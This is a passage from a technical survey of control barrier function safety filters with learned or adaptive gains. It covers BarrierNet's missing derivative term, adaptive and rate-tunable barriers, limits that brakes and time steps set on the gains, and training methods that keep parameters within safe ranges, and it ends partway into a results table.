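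BarrierNet treats $\dot k_1$ as zero. This makes the filter stricter than necessary while $k_1$ rises, but while $k_1$ falls, the filter requires too little braking, by $|\dot k_1|\,d$. For example, if the vehicle is 4 m away and closing at 2 m/s, both gains are 1, and $k_1$ is falling by 0.5 per second, the full condition requires braking at 2 m/s², but BarrierNet's condition lets the vehicle keep its speed.

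The missing term matters even though it is proportional to $d$ and so shrinks near the wall. The second stage is meant to keep $\psi_1$ nonnegative, and a moving vehicle reaches the boundary $\psi_1 = 0$ while $d$ is still positive. At that boundary, the full condition requires $\dot\psi_1 \ge 0$, but the shortened one requires only $\dot\psi_1 \ge \dot k_1 d$. If $k_1$ is falling, $\psi_1$ may become negative, and the next step of the proof of Theorem 8 no longer holds.

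This can cause a collision even when every other assumption is met. Suppose the vehicle again starts 4 m from the wall, closing at 2 m/s, with $k_2 = 0.25$. The network lowers $k_1$ steadily from 1 to 0.1 during the first second, then keeps it there. If the vehicle brakes only as hard as the shortened condition requires, it hits the wall after about 4.3 s at 0.4 m/s. With $k_1$ held at 1, it would never have reached the wall. At the start, the full condition requires braking at 5.1 m/s², and the shortened one at 1.5 m/s².

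BarrierNet's learned gain tends to fall as the safety condition becomes active, so the error has the dangerous sign just when the filter starts to change the policy's actions. The published tests show no collision traceable to this term, but they were not designed to isolate it.

If $k_2$ is constant, the shortened condition still guarantees something. It equals

$$\dot\varphi + k_1\,\varphi \ge 0, \qquad \varphi = \dot d + k_2\,d,$$

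which is the exact condition for a barrier with $k_2$ in the first stage and $k_1$ in the second. The filter then protects every start with $\varphi \ge 0$, however $k_1$ moves. In the collision example, $\varphi$ was $-1$ at the start. A designer who wants only one gain to vary can therefore put it in the last stage, where it needs no derivative. BarrierNet lets both gains vary, so neither order gives an exact condition.

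Computing the derivative is not always possible. A gain that depends on an observation $z$ changes at the rate $\nabla k_1 \cdot \dot z$, and for a camera image, $\dot z$ depends on how everything in view is moving. If the gain depends on the vehicle's speed, $\dot k_1$ contains the action, and the coefficient of $u$ in the condition becomes $1 + d\,\partial k_1/\partial \dot d$. At $d = 4$ m, this coefficient is zero when $\partial k_1/\partial \dot d = -0.25$, so the filter's choice of action no longer affects the condition.

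Holding the gain constant within each control step does not help either. The gain's derivative is then zero during the step, but $\psi_1$ jumps whenever the gain does. At 4 m, a drop of 0.05 in $k_1$ immediately lowers $\psi_1$ by 0.2 m/s. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the gains constant throughout each run. Vo's method has a similar omission even at relative degree 1. Its $h$ contains a varying offset, but the barrier condition has no term for the offset's rate of change.

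### Adaptive barriers

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, include the derivative term that BarrierNet omits. They give the first gain its own dynamics, $\dot k_1 = \nu$, and let the quadratic program choose $\nu$ together with the action:

$$u \ge -(k_1 + k_2)\,\dot d - (\nu + k_1 k_2)\,d, \qquad \nu \ge -k_1.$$

The second inequality is a barrier condition that keeps the gain from becoming negative. A soft requirement also pulls the gain toward a preset value. The last gain needs no dynamics, and the program can set it directly.

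In the general definition, $h$ is an adaptive barrier if every gain except the last is a high-order barrier for its own dynamics and the combined condition can be met for all states and gains in the protected sets. The invariance theorem then covers any Lipschitz choice of $u$ and $\nu$, provided all stages start non-negative.

The extra variable gives the program a solution in more cases. Suppose the vehicle is 4 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, with both gains at 1 and brakes that can deliver 3 m/s². It could stop within 2.7 m, but constant gains require braking at 4 m/s², so the program has no solution. If $\nu = 0.25$, the requirement drops to 3 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. In a cruise-control simulation, Xiao and colleagues lowered the braking limit from 0.37 to 0.2 times gravity after the safety condition became active, as if the tires were slipping. The program with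 constant gains became infeasible, while the adaptive one had a solution throughout.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that, if $h$ is positive at the start, the adaptive condition is necessary and sufficient for it to stay positive. A condition with constant gains is only sufficient, so it excludes some safe trajectories. The adaptive condition is necessary because, as long as $h > 0$, some finite gain exceeds $-\dot h/h$. Gains for the later stages exist by the same reasoning. These gains must also be differentiable, and Xiao and colleagues concede that solving a program at each time step does not usually guarantee this.

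Later versions change where the flexibility enters. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* keeps the design above as its parameter-adaptive type and adds a second type with a relaxation variable in place of varying gains. *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (2023) multiplies $h$ itself by a positive variable $a(t)$, which leaves the safe set unchanged. Dividing the first stage by $a$ shows the effect:

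$$\dot h + \Big(k_1 + \frac{\dot a}{a}\Big)\,h \ge 0.$$

If $a$ grows by 50% per second, the effective gain rises by 0.5. The method needs barriers to keep the auxiliary variables positive, but no constraints to limit their growth.

### Rate-tunable barriers

Parwana and Panagou's rate-tunable barriers allow a wider range of changes. Any parameters of the class-K functions may vary, and several barriers may apply at once. The parameters form a vector $\Theta$ that follows its own differential equation and stays in a compact set. The function $h$ is a rate-tunable barrier if, for every safe starting state, some starting value of $\Theta$ makes the barrier condition satisfiable at all later times.

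This definition is weaker than the usual one, which requires a permitted action at every state for one fixed class-K function. Garg and colleagues note that a rate-tunable barrier needs a permitted action only along the trajectory, since the starting parameters may depend on the starting state. If $\Theta$ is the same constant for every starting state, the definition reduces to the usual one.

Parwana and Panagou then assume that all safe trajectories stay in a fixed compact region, and prove that the safe sets are forward invariant exactly when some input keeps all the barriers compatible, meaning that one action satisfies every condition at once. To prove sufficiency, they use the compactness of the parameter set to replace the varying class-K functions with fixed ones that are at least as permissive. The standard comparison argument then works stage by stage. To prove necessity, they take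 any safe trajectory and define a function of $r$ as the fastest rate at which $h$ falls when its value is at most $r$. This function is non-decreasing, and the trajectory satisfies the barrier condition with a class-K function that lies above it.

The necessity argument can fail for trajectories that touch the boundary. A vehicle that starts 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops exactly at the wall, which is safe. At distance $d$ from the wall, its closing speed is $2\sqrt d$, so the first gain has to be at least $2/\sqrt d$. This bound is 2 at 1 m, 4 at 0.25 m and 20 at 1 cm, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, so no compact set of linear gains contains all these values. No class-K function that is differentiable at zero lies above $2\sqrt d$ either. The 2020 theorem excludes this case by requiring $h$ to stay strictly positive.

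Even where the equivalence holds, it gives no method for finding a valid update rule. Parwana and Panagou therefore propose a projection that accepts any desired gain, including one from a heuristic, and raises it if it is too low. For the first stage of the braking vehicle, the new gain is

$$k_1 = \max\!\Big(-c\,\frac{\dot d}{d},\ k_1^{\text{desired}}\Big), \qquad c \ge 1,$$

where the algorithm evaluates $d$ and $\dot d$ at the predicted next state. At 4 m and 2 m/s with $c = 1.2$, a desired gain of 0.3 becomes 0.6. The factor $c$ keeps $\psi_1$ away from zero. If the brakes can deliver at most $b$, the second gain has to satisfy

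$$k_2 \ge -\frac{b + k_1\,\dot d + \dot k_1\,d}{\dot d + k_1\,d}.$$

When the vehicle is 4 m away and closing at 4 m/s, with $b = 3$ and $k_1$ constant at 1.2, this bound is 2.25. With several barriers, the algorithm solves a small linear program to find the lowest gains for which a single action satisfies all the barrier constraints.

The algorithm sets derivatives one order higher than the adaptive method does. For a two-stage barrier, it chooses $\ddot k_1$ and $\dot k_2$, neither of which appears in the condition on the action. The values of $k_1$, $\dot k_1$ and $k_2$ are therefore already fixed when the filter solves for $u$, and no term has to be dropped from the condition. A trained network could be attached in the same way if it output proposed changes to the gains and the algorithm integrated them.

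The formula for the sampled version of this step can make the gain oscillate. It picks the $\ddot k_1$ that brings the gain to its new value at the end of the time step, but the gain is still changing at that point. With steps of 0.1 s, raising a resting gain by 0.05 leaves it rising at 1 per second. If the desired value then stays the same, the rate alternates between $-1$ and $1$ at successive steps. At 4 m, this moves the braking requirement up and down by as much as 4 m/s².

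In a cruise-control simulation, the filter with constant gains became infeasible before the end of the 50-second run, while the rate-tunable filter stayed feasible and safe. Its second-stage gain rose as the car approached its braking limit and later returned to the original 0.7. The projection only raises gains, so it keeps the program solvable but does not make the filter more cautious. In another test, with a vehicle between two moving ones, Parwana and Panagou also count a run as a failure if $h$ falls to zero, at which point the required gain becomes infinite.

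## How actuator limits and time steps defeat a trained gain

The invariance proofs place no upper limit on a first-order gain because they assume unlimited actuators and a filter that corrects the action at every instant. Real brakes have a maximum force, and a digital controller holds each action for a whole time step. Both constraints limit how large the gain can safely be, but a task loss that pushes the gain upward has no term to keep it within those limits.

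### The largest first gain that the brakes allow

Suppose the braking vehicle can slow down by at most $a_{\max}$ and its speed never exceeds $v_{\max}$. With $v = -\dot d$ for the closing speed, the two-stage condition is

$$u \ge (k_1 + k_2)\,v - k_1 k_2\,d,$$

and the theorem covers the states with $v \le k_1 d$. The barrier is valid only if the brakes can meet the condition at every one of these states. At a given speed, the required braking is greatest where the gap is smallest, which is on the edge $d = v/k_1$. There the terms in $k_2$ cancel and the condition becomes $u \ge k_1 v$. The barrier is therefore valid up to $v_{\max}$ only if

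$$k_1 \le \frac{a_{\max}}{v_{\max}}.$$

No choice of $k_2$ can make up for a first gain above this limit. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for linear systems with linear constraints. If the earlier gains are fixed, raising the last gain can only relax the condition inside the covered region, and it has no effect on the edge, where the last stage is zero. Resolving a conflict on the edge therefore requires changing something else.

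Suppose the vehicle starts 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s². The gain $k_1$ must be at least 0.75 to cover this start, but at most 0.67 to be valid at speeds up to 3 m/s. No constant first gain satisfies both conditions, although the vehicle needs only 2.25 m to stop.

A filter with an invalid barrier can still work from this start. With both gains at 1, it requires braking of exactly 2 m/s² at first and less afterward. But at 3 m and 3 m/s, the same filter requires 3 m/s² and has no solution, even though the vehicle could still stop. This failure would not show up in training runs that always start at 4 m.

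A higher second gain delays infeasibility. With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 10$, the filter does not intervene on a policy that holds 3 m/s until the gap is 3.3 m. About 0.13 s later, at 2.9 m and 2.8 m/s, the required braking exceeds 2 m/s² and the program becomes infeasible. Full braking could still prevent a crash, because it would stop the vehicle within 2.0 m. On the edge of the covered region, full braking is enough to avoid a collision as long as $k_1 \le 2a_{\max}/v$. At 3 m/s, a first gain between 0.67 and 1.33 can therefore make the program infeasible in states from which the vehicle could still be saved. Above 1.33, the covered region includes states from which a collision is unavoidable.

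Mousavi and colleagues repaired a similar failure in a point mass with five linear constraints and an acceleration limit of 2. With the original gains, the covered region included a state where one constraint required an acceleration of 2.6. They halved the first gain of the two position limits, which removed that state from the region. Any common last gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) then kept the program solvable throughout the region. The intended safe set stayed the same, but the guarantee applies to fewer starting states.

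### Class-K functions that follow the stopping distance

A linear first stage matches braking limits poorly. Kim gives the exact condition for stopping before a wall as $d \ge v^2/(2a_{\max})$, so the safe speed grows with the square root of the gap $d$. The largest valid linear gain requires a gap of $v\,v_{\max}/a_{\max}$, which is $2v_{\max}/v$ times the stopping distance, so the relative excess is largest at low speed. In the example, the required gap is 4.5 m instead of 2.25 m at 3 m/s, and 1.5 m instead of 0.25 m at 1 m/s.

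The class-K function $\sqrt{2a_{\max}d}$ would match the limit exactly, but its slope is infinite at the wall. A designer can avoid this by making the function linear near the wall:

$$\alpha_1(d) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,d & d \le d_0 \\ \sqrt{2a_{\max}\,(d - d_0/2)} & d > d_0 \end{cases} \qquad d_0 = \frac{a_{\max}}{\kappa^2}.$$

The two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet. On the edge $v = \alpha_1(d)$, the required braking is $\alpha_1'(d)\,v$, which equals $\kappa^2 d$ on the linear piece and $a_{\max}$ on the other, so it stays within the limit at every speed. With $\kappa = 2$ per second and a braking limit of 2 m/s², the function is linear for the last 0.5 m, and the filter can handle an approach at 3 m/s from 2.5 m away. The start at 4 m is now well inside the protected region.

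This function acts like a gain that depends on the state, with the ratio $\alpha_1(d)/d$ rising from 0.97 at 4 m to 2 near the wall. Because the function is a fixed function of distance, the filter can compute its derivative exactly, whereas BarrierNet has to drop a term.

Another approach builds the braking limit into the barrier. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) defines the barrier as the worst value the original constraint would reach under a fixed emergency control law. For the wall, with full braking as the emergency law, this gives $H = d - v^2/(2a_{\max})$, the distance from the wall at which the vehicle would stop. The action appears in the first derivative of $H$, and full braking keeps $H$ constant. Training can therefore use any positive gain, as it can with an ordinary first-order barrier.

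*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) shows the value of a speed-dependent gain on a simulated aircraft that cruises on wings and lands vertically. Fixed low parameters were safe but made the aircraft react too cautiously to an obstacle. With fixed high parameters, the program became infeasible near the obstacle and the aircraft crashed. A learned rule kept the parameters low at high speed, so the aircraft slowed down early and the program stayed feasible. This is consistent with a limit proportional to $1/v$.

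### The limit set by the time step

The closing-gap vehicle can stop at once, so its brakes put no limit on the gain, but its controller does. Suppose the controller holds each command for $\Delta t$. The fastest approach that the filter allows is $u = -\gamma d$, which leaves a gap of

$$d + u\,\Delta t = (1 - \gamma\,\Delta t)\,d$$

at the end of the step. This is non-negative only if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{\Delta t}.$$

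With steps of 0.1 s, the limit on the gain is 10 per second. At a gain of 15 per second, the filter lets a vehicle 0.2 m from the wall close at 3 m/s. The vehicle satisfies the barrier condition when the filter checks it, but is 0.1 m inside the wall by the next step.

If a task loss keeps raising the gain, training can push it past this limit unless the output layer caps it. The gain of 13.38 learned for the wheeled robot in *Opt-ODENet* was far below the limit of 100 for the simulation's 0.01 s steps. With the 0.2 s steps that Li and colleagues use, the limit for a first-order gain would be 5 if the controller holds its action throughout each step.

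When an obstacle is curved or the vehicle has momentum, $\dot h$ can change during a step even though the action is constant. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, deal with this by adding a margin. Let $\eta$ be the fastest rate at which $\dot h$ can fall during a step. In the sign convention used here, their condition is

$$L_f h + L_g h\,u + \frac{\rho}{\Delta t}\,h \ge \tfrac12\,\Delta t\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1.$$

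If it holds at the start of a step, where the barrier value is $h_k$, then at a time $\tau$ into the step

$$h \ge \Big(1 - \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\Delta t}\Big)h_k + \tfrac12\,\eta\,\tau\,(\Delta t - \tau).$$

Both terms are non-negative until the next step begins, so the system is safe between samples as well as at them. This limits how large the gain $\rho/\Delta t$ can be and how small the margin can be. Training on a loss that is lowest at the nominal action raises the gain and shrinks the margin, which pushes both toward the unsafe side of their limits.

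The margin keeps the system out of part of the safe set, up to a barrier value of $\eta\,\Delta t^2/(2\rho)$. Halving the time step therefore cuts this loss to a quarter, compared with a half under the older conditions that Breeden and colleagues tested. For a simulated wheeled robot with 0.1 s steps, the loss was 0.013 units of distance, compared with at least 0.53 for the other methods. The smaller margin let the robot drive through a corridor 0.3 units wide, where the best of the other methods stopped it.

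The same result applies to the second stage of the braking vehicle, with $\psi_1$ in place of $h$. The second gain must satisfy $k_2 \le 1/\Delta t$. If the vehicle can accelerate as hard as it brakes, $\dot\psi_1$ can fall at a rate of $k_1 a_{\max}$, so the margin must be at least $\tfrac12 \Delta t\,k_1 a_{\max}$. The brakes have to supply this margin too, which lowers the limit on the first gain to

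$$k_1 \le \frac{a_{\max}}{v_{\max} + \tfrac12\,a_{\max}\,\Delta t}.$$

In the example with 0.1 s steps, the limit drops only from 0.67 to 0.65. The brakes are the main restriction on the first gain, and the time step restricts the second.

### Collisions at high gains

Kim tested how the gain affects a robot with momentum. The robot moved in a 10 m square with 10 round obstacles, could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and updated its action every 0.01 s. The barrier had two stages with equal gains. Kim ran 100 random trials for each combination of gain and speed limit. At gains of 1 and 2, no trial had a collision or an infeasible program at any speed limit. For the higher gains, the table gives the percentage of trials with a collision, then the percentage in which the program became infeasible.

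| Both gains | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 32 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 68 / 4 | 63 / 5 | 60 / 8 |
| 5 | 50 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 77 / 2 | 74 / 7 |

At a speed limit of 2 m/s, the collision rate jumps from zero at a gain of 2 to 31% at a gain of 3, and it reaches 80% at a gain of 5. If the gain drifted from 2 to 4 during training, it would pass this jump, but the change would look modest in a training log.

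Collisions were also far more common than solver failures. At gains of 5 and a limit of 3 m/s, 82% of trials ended in a collision but the program became infeasible in only 2%, so monitoring only for infeasibility would have missed most of the collisions.

The formula for a wall explains only part of the table. At 1 m/s it limits the first gain to 5, yet half the trials at that setting had a collision. At 5 m/s it gives a limit of 1, yet gains of 2 caused no failures. The formula covers every state the vehicle could reach in front of a single wall, whereas Kim's robot met ten obstacles, sometimes several at once, and probably never reached many of the worst states. Kim does not separate these effects, and warns that a setting with no collisions may still be invalid. Statistically, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

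Kim ran the same test on two passively safe systems, a robot that sets its velocity directly and a three-joint arm that sets its joint speeds. No gain from 1 to 5 caused a collision or an infeasible program. Neither did a crude constraint that only required the next position to be free of obstacles. On the robot with momentum, a similar constraint applied two steps ahead led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials.

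A collision-free demonstration on a passively safe system is therefore almost no evidence that a gain would be safe on a machine with momentum. If a designer used the wheeled robot's learned gain of 13.38 as the first gain for a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², the barrier would be valid only up to 0.37 m/s.

When obstacles move, a robot that stops can still be hit. In Kim's crowd simulation, a velocity-controlled robot moved among up to 20 moving obstacles and updated its action every 0.1 s. With 20 obstacles, a policy trained without a barrier term in its reward collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes, and adding a barrier filter reduced this to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to incompatible constraints, limited actuation and errors from the time step.

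### Conditions that conflict with each other

A filter can become infeasible even if its actuators have no limits. Parwana and Panagou (2022), in *Recursive Feasibility Guided Optimal Parameter Adaptation of Differential Convex Optimization Policies*, give the example of a car between a slow vehicle ahead and a faster one behind. The rear vehicle is at position $t$, the front one is at $1 + ct$ with $c < 1$, and the car sets its own speed $u$. The barriers are $h_1 = x - t$ and $h_2 = 1 + ct - x$. If both have gain $\gamma$, the continuous-time conditions are

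$$1 - \gamma h_1 \le u \le c + \gamma h_2.$$

A permitted speed exists as long as $\gamma(h_1 + h_2) \ge 1 - c$. The two barrier values always add up to the remaining gap, $1 - (1-c)t$, so the program stays solvable until

$$t = \frac{1}{1-c} - \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

At $c = 0.3$, the gap closes completely after 1.43 s. The program fails after 0.43 s at a gain of 1 and after 1.23 s at a gain of 5. A higher gain helps here because the rear barrier no longer requires a high speed while there is still room. Conflicts between barriers can therefore set a lower limit on the gain, in addition to the upper limit set by limited brakes and time steps.

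Whether barriers can conflict depends on the directions in which they restrict the action. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several outputs are always compatible if each output responds to the inputs in an independent direction and the inputs are unlimited. This guarantee no longer holds when the inputs are limited. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a state limit and an input limit may be impossible to meet together even if each can be met alone.

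Mousavi and colleagues consider several barriers that act along the same direction. Each barrier sets an upper or lower bound on the same number, and a solution exists if the highest lower bound is no greater than the lowest upper bound. In a simulated aircraft, the limits on sideslip and sideways load both acted through the rudder. A filter that enforced only the roll-rate and sideslip limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Adding the load limit to the filter kept the load at 0.00771 g without breaking the other two limits.

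### Solver failures during training

During training, an infeasible program stops the simulation and leaves no gradient. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their method with the CVXPY Layers library. They trained policies for groups of vehicles among obstacles, with fixed barrier gains. Each training update used 32 trajectories of 50 steps, so the solver had to solve at least 1,600 programs per update. As the problems grew, the solver repeatedly reported infeasibility or failed, especially with quadcopters.

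Part of the reason may be a conflict like the one described above. If a barrier depends only on a quadcopter's position, its second derivative contains the total thrust but not the torques that turn the craft. With three obstacles, the thrust alone must then satisfy three bounds.

Li and colleagues tried to fix the training by adding slack to every barrier condition, with a linear penalty of 10,000, which guarantees that the program has a solution. With five quadcopters, training had failed without slack and now succeeded, though the running cost was 25.4, compared with 23.1 for their own method. With 30 or 100 quadcopters, training broke down with or without slack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the linear system that the library solves to get the gradient. The system grows with the number of vehicles times the number of obstacles and becomes ill-conditioned, so small errors in its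 inputs cause large errors in its solution, which then build up over the 50 steps.

Their own method finds the filtered action by alternating between simple projections and differentiates only the last iteration, so the gradient is approximate. Training still succeeded in all six test problems, including the one with 100 quadcopters. The convergence proof assumes that the barrier conditions act in independent directions, which would not be true of three position barriers on the same quadcopter.

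A designer who adds slack must also choose which constraints to relax. The camera-based driving system built on BarrierNet relaxed the actuator limits in training and kept the barriers hard. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* puts slack only in the barrier conditions, so the filter never commands more than the actuators can deliver. Its optimization problem was solvable at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test, but safety was only approximate.

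Slack in the barrier constraint also makes the gain harder to train. When the required braking exceeds the limit, a heavily penalized slack keeps the vehicle at full braking, and a small change in the gain doesn't change the action. The immediate task loss therefore provides no gradient to lower a gain that is already too high.

### Training on future feasibility

A penalty on the violation does give a gradient, but the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the example with $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 10$, the program became infeasible at 2.9 m. At that state, raising $k_2$ by 1 would reduce the required braking by 0.08 m/s², so a gradient computed there raises the gain. But a higher $k_2$ also makes the vehicle brake later during the approach. With this effect included, raising $k_2$ by 1 increases the required braking at the same moment by about 0.03 m/s². A gradient through the whole trajectory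 would correctly lower the gain. At $k_2 = 4$, the required braking never exceeds 1.9 m/s² and the vehicle stops safely.

Parwana and Panagou proposed an early training method that takes this longer view. Their filter uses the discrete-time condition $h(t+1) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(t)$, with a separate parameter $\alpha$ for each barrier. They simulate the system over a horizon of $T$ steps, solve the program at each step, and backpropagate through the dynamics and the solutions. The next update depends on whether every program had a solution.

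If they all did, the method tries to increase the reward without losing feasibility. Let $\theta$ contain all the parameters, $R$ be the total reward and $e_t \ge 0$ be the constraints at step $t$. The change in the parameters, $\delta$, comes from a linear program:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \nabla_\theta R \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_t + \nabla_\theta e_t\,\delta \ge 0, \quad t = 1,\dots,T.$$

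The gradient of $e_t$ includes the effect of the parameters on all earlier states. This linear program always has a solution because $\delta = 0$ is allowed. In effect, it follows the reward gradient only as far as the predicted constraints permit.

If the program has no solution at step $T+1$, the method ignores the reward for the moment. It adds slack to every constraint at that step and finds the slack values with the smallest sum of squares that make the program solvable. The constraints with non-zero slack are the ones that caused the failure. The method then computes a parameter change that makes those constraints easier to satisfy while keeping steps 1 to $T$ feasible. It repeats this update until step $T+1$ also has a solution.

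In the shrinking-gap example with $c = 0.3$, Parwana and Panagou started the car from two positions, with two sets of initial parameters for each. The updates kept the program solvable at least as long as before. No parameters could keep it solvable forever, because the safe set disappears.

The second test used a wheeled robot that had to keep a moving leader within its camera's view. Three barriers set the minimum distance, the maximum distance and the viewing angle. The robot updated its parameters once per time step, with horizons of between 1 and 30 steps. It earned much higher rewards than with constant parameters and never lost feasibility. The reward was a smooth version of the lowest of the three barrier values, so improving performance also improved safety. The test does not show how well the method works when the reward favors risky parameters.

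The feasibility constraints are also only linear approximations around the current trajectory, so a large update can break them. Parwana and Panagou suggest small steps or more exact methods from constrained optimisation. The barrier conditions apply only at the sampling times, so the system could leave the safe set between them. The method needs a known model, and the number of gradients grows with the square of the horizon. Like the later rate-tunable barriers, it protects the simulated trajectory, not every start in the safe set. Parwana and Panagou left infeasibility caused by actuator limits to future work, so these experiments don't show whether the method would keep a trained gain within the limits of real brakes.

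## Ways to train the filter without losing the guarantee

Brakes, time steps and starting states limit the gains, but the task loss doesn't include these limits, so the training procedure has to enforce them. Parwana and Panagou's feasibility-guided updates enforce them along one simulated trajectory, and while the system runs, their later projection raises gains that are too low. Other methods restrict the values that training can reach, check new gains before the filter uses them, or keep the learned part out of the barrier condition.

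### Gains confined to a range

If the designer can work out which gains are safe, they can restrict training to those gains. Suppose the braking vehicle starts 4 m from the wall at up to 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and has a controller that updates every 0.1 s. The first gain must be at least 0.5 for the filter to cover every starting speed, and at most 0.95 so that the filter never demands more braking than the vehicle has. The time step limits the second gain to 10. With the margin that the time step requires, every pair of constant gains within these limits keeps the vehicle safe, so the guarantee holds throughout training, whatever the loss function.

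The output activation can enforce the range. With $k_1 = 0.5 + 0.45\,\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, the optimizer can change $s$ freely while $k_1$ stays between 0.5 and 0.95. Projection instead takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest allowed value, so a step from 0.9 to 1.1 would end at 0.95.

A gain bounded by a sigmoid is slow to move away from a bound once training has pushed it there, because at 99% of the range the sigmoid's slope is about 1/25 of its slope in the middle. A projected gain can leave the bound at the next step. Projection suits gains that are single trainable numbers. If a network computes the gain from an observation, a sigmoid works better, because clipping the network's output blocks the gradient whenever the output is out of range.

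Limiting the parameters to a range does not change the direction in which the loss gradient moves them, and it does not add the missing derivative term when a network varies the first gain during a run.

Zhang and Tron used an admissible set of this kind to fit the gains for their force-feedback joystick. The operator's edits during the replay change the strength of the force but not its direction. A Gaussian process interpolates the desired strength between edits and returns to the original strength far from them. Gradient descent through the quadratic program then fits the gains to the desired forces, while the admissible set keeps the gains positive and below an upper bound.

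In the simulated test, the fit used 358 recorded samples and 120 passes over them. Giving more weight to samples near the operator's edits raised the overall mean squared error to 1.57, from 1.45 with equal weights. Some mismatch remained in every version because a few constant gains cannot reproduce the operator's moment-to-moment changes.

The study also shows why the choice of parameters matters. Zhang and Tron do not train the stage gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. They train the coefficients of the combined condition,

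$$\ddot h + c_2\,\dot h + c_1\,h \ge 0,$$

and require both to be positive. This makes the corresponding linear system stable, but a stable system can still overshoot. Take $c_1 = 4$, $c_2 = 1$ and a vehicle at rest 4 m from the wall, with no limit on its acceleration. If the policy always asks for more speed than the filter allows, the vehicle hits the wall after 0.94 s at 5 m/s, although it satisfies the condition all the way there.

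The safety theorem also requires $c_2^2 \ge 4c_1$, because the coefficients correspond to two real stage gains only when this inequality holds. Training the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ directly enforces it, since every positive pair gives positive coefficients that satisfy it. Clipping each coefficient separately does not enforce it.

The missing inequality caused no danger in the haptic study because the drone carries out the operator's command whatever the filter computes. The study therefore tests how well bounded gains can match a person's preferences, but not whether they keep a machine safe. Zhang and Tron set the upper bound to avoid overly aggressive responses and did not derive it from the drone's actuator limits.

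### Updates that stay in the allowed set

Keeping each parameter within a range is not enough when the allowed values of one parameter depend on the others. Chen and colleagues face this problem because they train a whole controller matrix $K$ along with the filter. Their system is linear, $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, and the nominal action is $-Kx$. In the filter, they train the slope $\gamma$ of a linear class-K function and the inverse $R$ of the weight matrix, but keep $h$ fixed.

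The nominal controller must stay stabilizing throughout training, meaning that even without the filter it would bring the system to its target from any starting state. If an update breaks this property, the simulated trajectories can grow without limit. The loss then becomes huge or undefined, and training may not recover.

To express stability as conditions on the parameters, Chen and colleagues write $K = YQ^{-1}$ and require

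$$AQ + QA^\top - BY - Y^\top B^\top \prec 0, \qquad Q \succ 0, \qquad R \succ 0, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\succ 0$ means positive definite and $\prec 0$ means negative definite. The first two conditions ensure that a quadratic energy function decreases along every unfiltered trajectory. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when the determinants of all its upper-left square blocks are positive, so scalar inequalities can replace the matrix conditions. A system with two states and two inputs has seven of these inequalities, each written as $C_i(\theta) \le 0$ with a small tolerance.

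The update, called robust safe gradient flow, solves a small optimization problem to get $\Delta$, the change in the parameters:

$$\min_\Delta\ \nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\delta}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla C_i(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\delta} \le -\beta\delta\,C_i(\theta) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Without the constraints, the solution would be $\Delta = -\delta\nabla J$, an ordinary gradient step of size $\delta$. The constraints allow $C_i$ to approach zero only gradually, at a rate set by $\beta$. If the current parameters are allowed, the problem has a solution, because $\Delta = 0$ satisfies every constraint.

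The proof that the new parameters are also allowed takes two lines. Let $L_i$ bound how fast the gradient of $C_i$ can change. Then

$$C_i(\theta+\Delta) \le C_i(\theta) + \nabla C_i(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \frac{L_i}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

$$\le (1-\beta\delta)\,C_i(\theta) - \frac12\Big(\frac1\delta - L_i\Big)\|\Delta\|^2.$$

When $\delta$ is smaller than both $1/\beta$ and $1/L_i$, neither term on the last line is positive, so $C_i$ stays at or below zero. The result has the form of a discrete-time barrier condition on training, in which each update can shrink the distance $-C_i$ to the limit by at most a fraction $\beta\delta$.

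Chen and colleagues require only that the slope stay positive, but the same update could also enforce an upper limit. Suppose a gain is at 0.6, its limit is 0.67 and the derivative of the loss is $-2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an ordinary gradient step would raise the gain to 0.8. With $\beta = 5$, the constrained update raises it to 0.630, then to 0.649, and later updates bring it closer to 0.67 without passing it.

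The proof does not depend on the accuracy of the loss gradient, so Chen and colleagues can estimate the gradient from a sample of simulated trajectories. A poor estimate affects only how close training gets to a local optimum. If training starts slightly outside the allowed set, the updates move toward it as long as each small optimization problem has a solution. But the step size depends on the constants $L_i$. For determinants, these constants are finite only if the parameters stay in a bounded region, and large values of $L_i$ force small steps.

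All three tests used a point moving in the plane with its velocity as the control input, $\dot x = u$. Each update simulated trajectories from 512 starting points in steps of 0.02 s, and the slope began at 5. The loss was the final squared distance to the target plus 0.1 times the integral of the squared distance over the trajectory. Before training, the filter created stable resting points, where some trajectories ended instead of reaching the target.

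| Safe region | Resting points away from the target before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
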